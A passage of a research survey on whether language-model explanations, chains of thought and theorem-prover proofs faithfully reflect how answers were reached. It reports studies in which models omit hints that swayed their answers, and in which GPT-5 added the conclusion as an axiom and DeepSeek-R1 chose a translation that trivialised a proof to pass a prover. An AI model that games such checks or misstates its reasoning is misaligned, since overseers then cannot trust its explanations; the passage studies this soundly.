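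In one test, they cut each chain short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain from there before answering. They summarized each test with an "area over the curve", which is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever the cut or mistake comes, and higher if it changes often. These are the results for five of the sets:

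| Questions | Area, cut short | Area, with a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC, Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the three sets of science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. The most likely reason is that the model could already answer most of the science questions without the chain. The low rate doesn't prove that the chains misdescribed the model's reasoning, since the model might have used the same facts without writing them down. In the test with mistakes, the second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the altered sentences may not have contained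 one.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models wrote less faithful chains on most of the tasks they studied, but Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure they used. The results are compatible because they concern different properties. A larger model may not need its chain to reach the answer, yet may still describe more accurately what influenced that answer.

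To measure explanatory faithfulness, Siegel and colleagues inserted words into questions and counted how often explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. They also counted mentions of words that had no effect, because an explanation that repeated the whole question would mention every influential word and score 100% on the first count. If a model's explanations mention 60% of the influential words and 60% of the others, a mention doesn't indicate whether a word affected the answer.

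Hint tests apply the same idea to reasoning models. The low acknowledgment rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 came from a 2025 Anthropic study. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adds that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer chain is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

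The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 points apart. Siegel and colleagues' objection also applies, since a model that mentions every hint, whether or not the hint matters, would score 100%.

Hint tests examine one outside influence at a time. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the links between the steps themselves. They first work out which earlier steps each step needs as support. For a step A with support σ(A), they then measure

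I(A; other earlier steps | question, σ(A))

The *mutual information* here is how much the other earlier steps help to predict step A once the question and the steps that support it are known. Suppose a model writes that armor is heavy, that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts electricity, and then concludes that armor conducts electricity. The conclusion needs only the second and third statements. If removing the first makes the model less likely to write the conclusion, the model depends on a statement that its argument doesn't use. Liu and colleagues calculate an unfaithfulness score by adding up this hidden dependence over the whole chain and dividing it by the total dependence on earlier steps.

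Predictions were more uncertain when the chain was unfaithful, but unfaithful chains were weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly.

### What proof search excludes and what it moves

Proof search prevents some of these failures, but others reappear inside the networks that score the proof:

| Failure in a free-text chain | What happens in basic Entailer and NELLIE |
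|---|---|
| The model writes one argument and bases its answer on another | Excluded from the final choice, which depends on the proof scores |
| A sentence elsewhere in the chain secretly supports a step | Largely excluded, because the classifier judges each step separately |
| The model argues for an answer it already favors | Moved into the step scores, through belief bias, and into premises that restate the hypothesis |
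| A hint affects the answer without appearing in the reasoning | Moved into any scoring network that also reads the question |

The last row applies to NELLIE, whose filters use the question text. The question and answer option are optional inputs to Entailer's network, which Tafjord and colleagues trained both with and without them.

In proof search, the lower levels of the tree may also often make no difference to the answer. When Tafjord and colleagues limited Entailer's proofs to one level, a crude version of cutting a chain short, its accuracy hardly changed. This comparison isn't conclusive, because individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

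Breaking a question into simpler ones may itself make a model rely more on its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed models' answers much more often when they had decomposed the question than when they had written an ordinary chain of thought. But those models still wrote their own final answers, so the result doesn't show how an entailment classifier would respond to a corrupted premise.

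### The missing experiment

The most direct test of an entailment tree would be to make one leaf false, keep the rest fixed, and record what happens to the scores and the answer. Neither the Entailer paper nor the NELLIE paper includes such a test, and no one else appears to have published one for these systems.

A false leaf can leave the step valid or break it, so the experiment needs several versions of each step. All of the versions below have the same conclusion, that a suit of armor conducts electricity:

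| Change | Premises | Are the premises true? | What should the step score be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | Yes | High |
| New wording | Armor consists of metal; electricity can flow through metal | Yes | High |
| False leaves, valid step | Armor is made of wood; wood conducts electricity | No | High |
| One false leaf, broken step | Armor is made of wood; metal conducts electricity | No | Low |
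| True but irrelevant leaf | Armor is made of metal; metal conducts heat | Yes | Low |
| No premises | – | – | Low |

Replacing a leaf with an irrelevant one is the most revealing change because every sentence stays true. In the armor proof, the invented scores of 0.98 and 0.97 for the premises and 0.95 for the step multiply to 0.90. If the new premise about heat also scores 0.97, only a lower step score can reduce the total. If the step score falls to 0.10, Entailer rejects the step, as it should. If it falls only to 0.90, the proof still scores 0.86 and could win with a premise that doesn't support the answer.

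Removing all the premises tests how much the classifier relies on the conclusion alone, but the result would be harder to interpret because an empty list of premises is unlike anything in its training. Made-up words offer another check, and Poddar and colleagues used them in some of their syllogisms for a similar purpose. If a glorp is made of metal and metal conducts electricity, then a glorp conducts electricity, but no classifier can have learned that conclusion beforehand. If the glorp scored much lower than the armor, that would suggest that familiarity with the conclusion had raised the armor's score.

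The next stage would let the system search again after the change. With NELLIE, researchers could delete the fact that a suit of armor is made of metal, along with any close paraphrases. NELLIE might then find a sound proof through steel, and keeping the same answer would be reasonable. If it kept the answer with a worse proof, the original tree would have been misleading about what the answer depended on. People would have to judge the replacement proofs without knowing which fact was missing.

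Both systems sample their proposals at random, so researchers would also have to repeat the search unchanged and after deleting an unrelated fact. In TeachMe, about 126 answers changed for a net gain of only 22, which shows how much these controls matter. If 10% of answers change by chance and deleting a leaf raises this to 20%, researchers would need roughly 200 questions per condition to detect the difference reliably.

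Recent work on chains of thought offers two lessons for the design. The instructions for writing corrupted reasoning in *RFEval* (2026) forbid stating the final answer, so the tested model can't copy it. A falsified leaf should not reveal which option to choose either. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps only in chains that led to correct answers, to separate bad reasoning from failure at the task. A test of entailment trees should also include wrong answers, because that is when a user relies on the proof to find the error.

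A theorem prover would automatically pass the tests on individual steps, because it uses only the axioms it is given and can't recognize a familiar conclusion.

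## Checking by theorem prover: valid proofs and faithful translations

A theorem prover is a program that finds or checks proofs using fixed rules of logic. It accepts only formulas, so recent systems use a language model to translate the English first.

When a prover reports success, it is easy to conclude too much. Three claims need separate evidence:

| Claim | What could establish it |
|---|---|
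| The proof is valid | The prover |
| The translation keeps the meaning | A comparison of the formulas with the original sentences |
| The proof is why the model gave its answer | The system's design, or an experiment that changes the proof and records the answer |

### The armor explanation in formal logic

The armor example shows how much depends on the translation. A plain version looks like this, where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then":

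| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| A suit of armor is made of metal | ∀x (Armor(x) → MadeOf(x, metal)) |
| Metal conducts electricity | Conducts(metal) |
| To prove: a suit of armor conducts electricity | ∀x (Armor(x) → Conducts(x)) |

No prover can derive the last line from the other two. A common way to test an inference is to assume the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, then look for a contradiction. Here there is no contradiction, because we can imagine a world where metal conducts, armor is made of metal and armor does not conduct.

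The proof needs a bridging premise, that an object conducts if its material does:

∀x ∀m (MadeOf(x, m) ∧ Conducts(m) → Conducts(x))

Now the prover can derive that any suit of armor is made of metal, combine this with the fact that metal conducts, and apply the bridge. Writing the bridge down is useful because it isn't always true. For example, a steel doorknob covered in thick enamel won't conduct at its surface. The looser standard of entailment allows such exceptions, but a formula that begins with "for every x" does not.

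A translator could also have written "metal conducts electricity" as

∀x (MadeOf(x, metal) → Conducts(x))

which means that anything made of metal conducts. With this reading the proof goes through and needs no extra premise. Both readings of the English are reasonable, so whether the explanation has a gap depends on the translator. A language model can close a gap in an argument while translating it, and the finished proof won't show that it did.

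### Explanation-Refiner and its successor

Explanation-Refiner, published in 2024, combined a language model with the prover Isabelle and sent failed proofs back to the model for repair. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, improved on it with a system called Faithful-Refiner. (NLI is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another.) The new system takes a hypothesis and an explanation made of several sentences, and works as follows:

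1. The language model parses each sentence, marking its subject, verb and object.
2. Guided by the parse, it translates the explanation into axioms, which the prover takes as given, and the hypothesis into a theorem to be proved.
3. It compares the quantifiers with what it knows about the world. If it has translated "many consumers" as "every consumer", for example, it should change that to "some".
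4. Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and the model gets up to five attempts to fix them.
5. The system asks the prover to derive "False" from the axioms. If that works, the axioms contradict each other and would prove anything, so the model revises them.
6. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes the theorem to several automatic provers. If one of them succeeds, the explanation counts as valid.
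7. If they all fail, the model extracts simple if-then relations from the explanation, and a separate program works out what else follows from them. The model uses the results to sketch a proof in small steps, which the provers try one at a time.
8. The system returns the failed step to the model, which rewrites the explanation. The cycle then starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Explanation-Refiner had a similar loop but lacked the parsing, the checks on quantifiers and consistency, and the derived if-then relations.

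The parse matters because the formulas are more detailed than those in the armor example. Both systems treat each action as a thing in its own right, with participants attached to it. "A magnet attracts a penny", for example, becomes

∃x y e (Magnet(x) ∧ Penny(y) ∧ Attract(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y))

In words, there is an attracting event e, with a magnet as its agent and a penny as the thing attracted. This notation can preserve a lot of detail, but it gives the model many chances to drop a participant or attach one to the wrong event.

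Quan and colleagues tested both systems on 100 WorldTree explanations, using four language models:

| Model | Explanation-Refiner: valid at first | After repair | Mean rounds | Faithful-Refiner: valid at first | After repair | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 15% | 5.23 | 6% | 52% | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 4% | 5.00 | 5% | 47% | 4.75 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 13% | 4.18 | 9% | 56% | 3.86 |
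| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 31% | 4.52 | 7% | 73% | 3.55 |

The improvement is large for every model. Annotators wrote WorldTree's explanations for people, who supply bridging premises themselves, so an explanation can fail the prover's check and still be good. Some failures must also come from faulty translations of good explanations. The low starting figures therefore don't mean that over 90% of the explanations are bad. The prover's result alone doesn't show which of these causes led to a failure.

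Quan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the shares of WorldTree explanations that ended up with a proof:

| Version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56% | 73% |
| Without the quantifier check | 49% | 70% |
| Without the if-then relations | 38% | 58% |
| Without syntax repair | 24% | 46% |
| With only "provable" or "not provable" as feedback | 17% | 41% |

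The prover was most useful for showing where the argument failed. Reporting only whether the argument was valid did not identify which of perhaps ten sentences the model needed to revise.

### What repair does to an explanation

One published WorldTree example has the hypothesis that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. Some of the ten sentences in the original explanation supported the idea that deer might die, because fire harms living things and killing is a kind of harm. Others supported the idea that they might leave, because natural disasters can drive animals out of an environment.

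The prover failed at first because nothing connected the symbol for "forest fire" with the symbol for "wildfire". The explanation defined a wildfire as a forest catching fire, which is enough for a human reader, but the translation of that sentence never used the "forest fire" symbol. The model added the premise that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire, which made up for a flaw in the translation more than a gap in the explanation, and the proof succeeded in the next round.

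The proof needs only six sentences:

- A forest fire is a wildfire.
- A wildfire is a natural disaster.
- Natural disasters can make animals leave an environment.
- Deer are animals.
- Forests are environments.
- Woodland means forest.

Faithful-Refiner keeps only the sentences that the proof uses, which leaves five of the original ten and one new sentence. It drops everything about fire harming living things. The proof is still valid, since "die or leave" follows from "leave" alone, but a pupil could not learn from it why deer might die in a fire.

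The translation also changed the meaning of the sentence about natural disasters. As a formula, it reads:

∀x y z (NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → ∃e (Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)))

The axiom drops the word "can" and doesn't require the animal, the disaster and the environment to be in the same place. It therefore implies that a wildfire in Canada makes every monkey leave the Amazon. The theorem does follow from the axioms, and the quantifier check didn't prevent the mistake. The false proof that penguins can fly relied on a similar ambiguity. The translator has to choose between "all" and "typically" to use a prover, but a reader who sees only the English sentence still can't tell which one the proof used.

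The repaired explanation therefore differs from the original. Annotators had written the original for an answer they already knew, so no model had used it to choose an answer. But if NELLIE picked an answer because of one proof and a repair loop then replaced that proof with a valid one, the reader would see a better argument that was post-hoc, because it had played no part in the choice.

A system could avoid this by sending every answer option through the loop and choosing according to the results. But the loop is built to add whatever premise is missing, so it could also prove wrong options. A model could prove that a T-shirt conducts electricity just by adding the premise that T-shirts are made of metal. Apart from the quantifier check, no step in the pipeline compares a new premise with the facts.

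### Measuring whether the translation keeps the meaning

Quan and colleagues measured translation quality by turning each formula back into simple English with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. On WorldTree, the average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.42 with Explanation-Refiner to 0.60 with the new system.

Their own example shows how coarse this measure is. For the sentence "The boy is inside of the building", a correct formula scored 0.93, and one that left out the building still scored 0.81, well above the WorldTree average. Dropping a word like "can" might hardly affect the score, although it can turn a true sentence into a false one.

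They also counted errors by hand in samples of 100 translated problems for each model. The results suggest that a wrong quantifier rarely stops a proof. Without the quantifier check, 19% of GPT-4o's WorldTree translations and 38% of DeepSeek-V3's contained a quantifier error, yet the number of successful proofs fell only slightly. On QASC, whose science questions each combine two facts, removing the check raised the success rate by three or four percentage points, though with 100 questions that could be chance. Counting finished proofs is therefore a poor way to tell whether a system needs better translations.

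The check did not remove all such errors. In versions with the check but without syntax repair, 16% of GPT-4o's translations and 27% of DeepSeek-V3's still had a wrong quantifier.

In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell bad translations from bad reasoning. A language model translates each step of a chain of thought twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly. If the two translations differ in meaning, or if an apparent error disappears after a harmless rewording, the system attributes the problem to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the problem to the reasoning and, where possible, gives a counterexample, like the imaginary world with armor that doesn't conduct.

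This check should catch unstable translations, which are common. It is less likely to catch a mistake that a model makes consistently. If both versions turned "can cause animals to leave" into "makes animals leave", they would agree and the check would pass.

### Do models cheat when they control the translation?

A model that both translates a problem and proves the resulting theorem can easily succeed by translating the problem into something provable, even if the translation is unfaithful. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended it.

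Kim and colleagues used 303 logic puzzles, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. None of them are science questions. Each puzzle states its premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in FOLIO, uncertain. The models wrote their translations and proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They had up to three attempts to produce code that compiled. The researchers ran each condition three times.

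In the one-pass setup, a model wrote the translation and the proof together, under one of three instructions:

- Decide the answer freely.
- Prove a specified answer, or report failure.
- Prove a specified answer, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but that figure can include outputs without a finished proof, because a model that answered "uncertain" could submit code that proved nothing. When free to choose, the models answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When told to prove something false, they usually reported failure. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming.

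The hint did have some effect. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 cases in which a proof compiled but the answer was wrong. It labeled the translation unfaithful in 35% of the cases with the hint (17 of 49) and 16% of those without it (12 of 75).

The judge called the other 95 translations faithful, but a faithful translation and a valid proof should give the right answer. These cases must therefore involve a faulty problem, an answer that didn't match the proof, or a mistake by the judge. Kim and colleagues found faulty problems, including some with contradictory premises. They also checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. The low rate of detected gaming is good evidence that the models didn't cheat openly, but weaker evidence that their translations were accurate.

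### Separating translation from proof

An obvious safeguard is to finalize the translation before starting the proof. Kim and colleagues had each model translate a problem, then gave it the translation and told it to add a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 cases, about 12% of its runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so once. After setting aside two cases from faulty problems, Kim and colleagues had the judge classify GPT-5's additions:

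| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other, or judged faithful | 4 |

The added axioms mostly seem to have been a last resort. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not others, it took 2.06 attempts on average when it added one and 1.31 when it didn't.

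DeepSeek-R1 made its errors in the translation. In one FOLIO problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a bridging rule that whoever wins the most medals at the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. It couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise and the conclusion the same formula, even though its reasoning text included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof took one line, the answer "true" matched the answer key, and the judge flagged no error.

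As with "metal conducts electricity", the choice is between a translation that leaves a visible gap and one that hides it. A simple program can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage, but it would miss DeepSeek-R1's change, which happened before there were any axioms to compare.

Separating the stages also lowered accuracy. On FOLIO, GPT-5 fell from 85% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1 from 87% to 76%. The setup may partly explain the drop, because a model that discovered a bad translation during the proof stage had no legitimate way to fix it. Translations also varied from run to run. In one problem, a premise beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

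These results may not carry over directly to science questions. In a puzzle, any axiom that the premises don't support is a fabrication, but an explanation of why armor conducts electricity has to draw on outside knowledge, so adding a premise is often appropriate. The 17 additions of general knowledge would be much less suspicious in a science explanation. The important questions would be whether the new premise is true and whether the reader can see that the model added it.

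### Adding missing knowledge on purpose

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGOS, which deliberately adds such premises to true-or-false problems that leave out common knowledge. One example, from a children's worksheet, asks whether an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text doesn't include the fact that white surfaces reflect sunlight, so a logic solver can't determine the answer.

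ARGOS first runs the solver to check whether the premises settle the question. If they don't, the solver returns every simple statement it can derive. ARGOS picks one or two of these, starting with those that share a person or thing with the most other statements, and prompts the language model for a commonsense rule that draws a conclusion from them, such as that a fox with a white coat reflects the sun. The model then scores the rule for common sense and relevance. If both scores are high enough, ARGOS adds the rule and runs the solver again.

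In ARGOS, the language model sometimes decides the answer instead of the solver. In each round, the model also answers the question five times with a chain of thought, and ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the answers agree strongly enough. ARGOS requires less agreement each round.

With Llama 3 8B, ARGOS answered 81% of a modified version of FOLIO correctly, compared with 71% for a majority vote over 20 chains of thought. Cotnareanu and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers by hand and found it sound for 85% of ARGOS's answers and 72% of those from an ordinary chain of thought. Whenever the solver had settled the question, all the added rules were correct, useful and new.

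They call sound reasoning "faithful", but the check doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer. When a vote decided the answer, they read only one of the chains behind it. When the solver decided, they counted the reasoning as sound if no added rule was wrong, on the grounds that a solver's logic is always valid. They don't report how many answers they checked, and the two methods got different questions right, so the 13-point gap is only a rough guide.

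The main experiments also left out problems whose translations failed. When Cotnareanu and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO but from 82% to 73% on QUAIL, a set of reading comprehension questions in everyday language. Science explanations in ordinary English may be closer to QUAIL than to FOLIO, which researchers wrote with logic in mind.

### What a soundness theorem covers

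Some systems also let a language model decide, during the proof, which basic statements are true. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a reasoner can still be sound, but the theorem does not guarantee that its conclusions are reliable.

For each basic statement, their system asks a language model two separate questions, whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two replies form a pair:

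| Can verify? | Can refute? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model treats the statement as true |
| No | Yes | The model treats it as false |
| Yes | Yes | The model contradicts itself |
| No | No | The model doesn't know |

In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets the reasoner prove anything. Allen and colleagues use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not make unrelated statements provable.

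Let Γ be a set of premises and φ a conclusion. The soundness theorem is

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ for every interpretation supplied by a language model

The left side means that the reasoner can derive φ from Γ. The right side means that φ holds whenever the premises do, given the truth values the model supplied. The proof relies on the fact that the system stores the model's first reply about each statement and always reuses it, so the replies form a fixed list of truth values. The logic was already known to be sound for any such list, so it is sound for this one.

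The soundness argument would still hold if the system chose truth values at random and stored them. If the model wrongly verifies that copper is magnetic and fails to refute it, the reasoner can soundly derive that a copper penny is magnetic. Storing the model's replies makes the mistake permanent. Allen and colleagues are clear that the theorem concerns how the reasoner handles truth values, not whether those values are correct.

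They measured correctness separately, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score is an average of the F1 for true and for false answers:

| Test | One question: score | Share judged | Two questions: score | Share judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.63 | 100% | 0.70 | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 0.66 | 100% | 0.74 | 58% |

These figures are averages for three large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o. Asking two questions helped mainly because the system gave no verdict when the replies conflicted or the model didn't know. The verdicts it did give were still often wrong. Newer models would probably do better.

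The design can flag conflicts between a database and a language model, a benefit that doesn't depend on the theorem. Allen and colleagues built a small database about medicines with planted errors, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived that Valium isn't addictive, GPT-4o refuted this, and the system flagged the conflict, one of 92 among 940 statements. A proof system for science questions could use the same method to flag a doubtful leaf, instead of reducing the model's assessment to a single score.

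### Whether the proof produced the answer

A prover also can't show that a model's answer came from its proof. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote its final answer on a separate line after the code, and the two didn't always match. On the Olympic problem, GPT-5 produced a proof that compiled but answered "uncertain" because the axiom it had added wasn't legitimate. That was the more honest answer, but it didn't come from the proof.

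DeepSeek-R1 produced a worse mismatch on another problem. The conclusion was about a design *by* Max, but the translation was about designs Max *adores*. According to the model's reasoning text, the answer was uncertain, but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false".

A system can rule out such mismatches by taking the prover's verdict as its answer. ARGOS does this whenever its solver settles the question, so those answers have system-level faithfulness. When it decides by vote instead, the added rules may have influenced the chains of thought, but no proof determined the answer. Voting seems to matter a great deal on FOLIO, where a solver-only version scored just 59%.

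Even when the prover decides the answer, the model chooses the axioms and how to translate them, and an existing bias towards one answer may have affected those choices. For component-level faithfulness, the proof would have to account for them too. The bias that affects an entailment classifier's scores can appear in the translation instead.

Training can widen the gap between answers and proofs. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic problems with four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the stated facts. The model earned a reward of 1 for choosing the right conclusion in the right format and 0 otherwise. Training improved its answers on eight other tests of mathematics and general reasoning, raising its average score from 49.4% to 60.1%.

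But the reward depended only on the model's final answer. A model could earn the full reward by ruling out three conclusions and picking the fourth without proving anything, or by writing an invalid proof of the right conclusion. Accuracy under this kind of training therefore doesn't measure how many of the proofs are valid, which requires a separate check of the written steps.

These artificial problems would also suit the experiment of deleting a fact and asking the question again. The result is hard to interpret on science questions because a system may find another sound proof. Wang and colleagues generate their problems so that each conclusion has only one possible proof. If a model still chose the same conclusion after a fact in that proof was deleted, it could not be relying on a valid proof.
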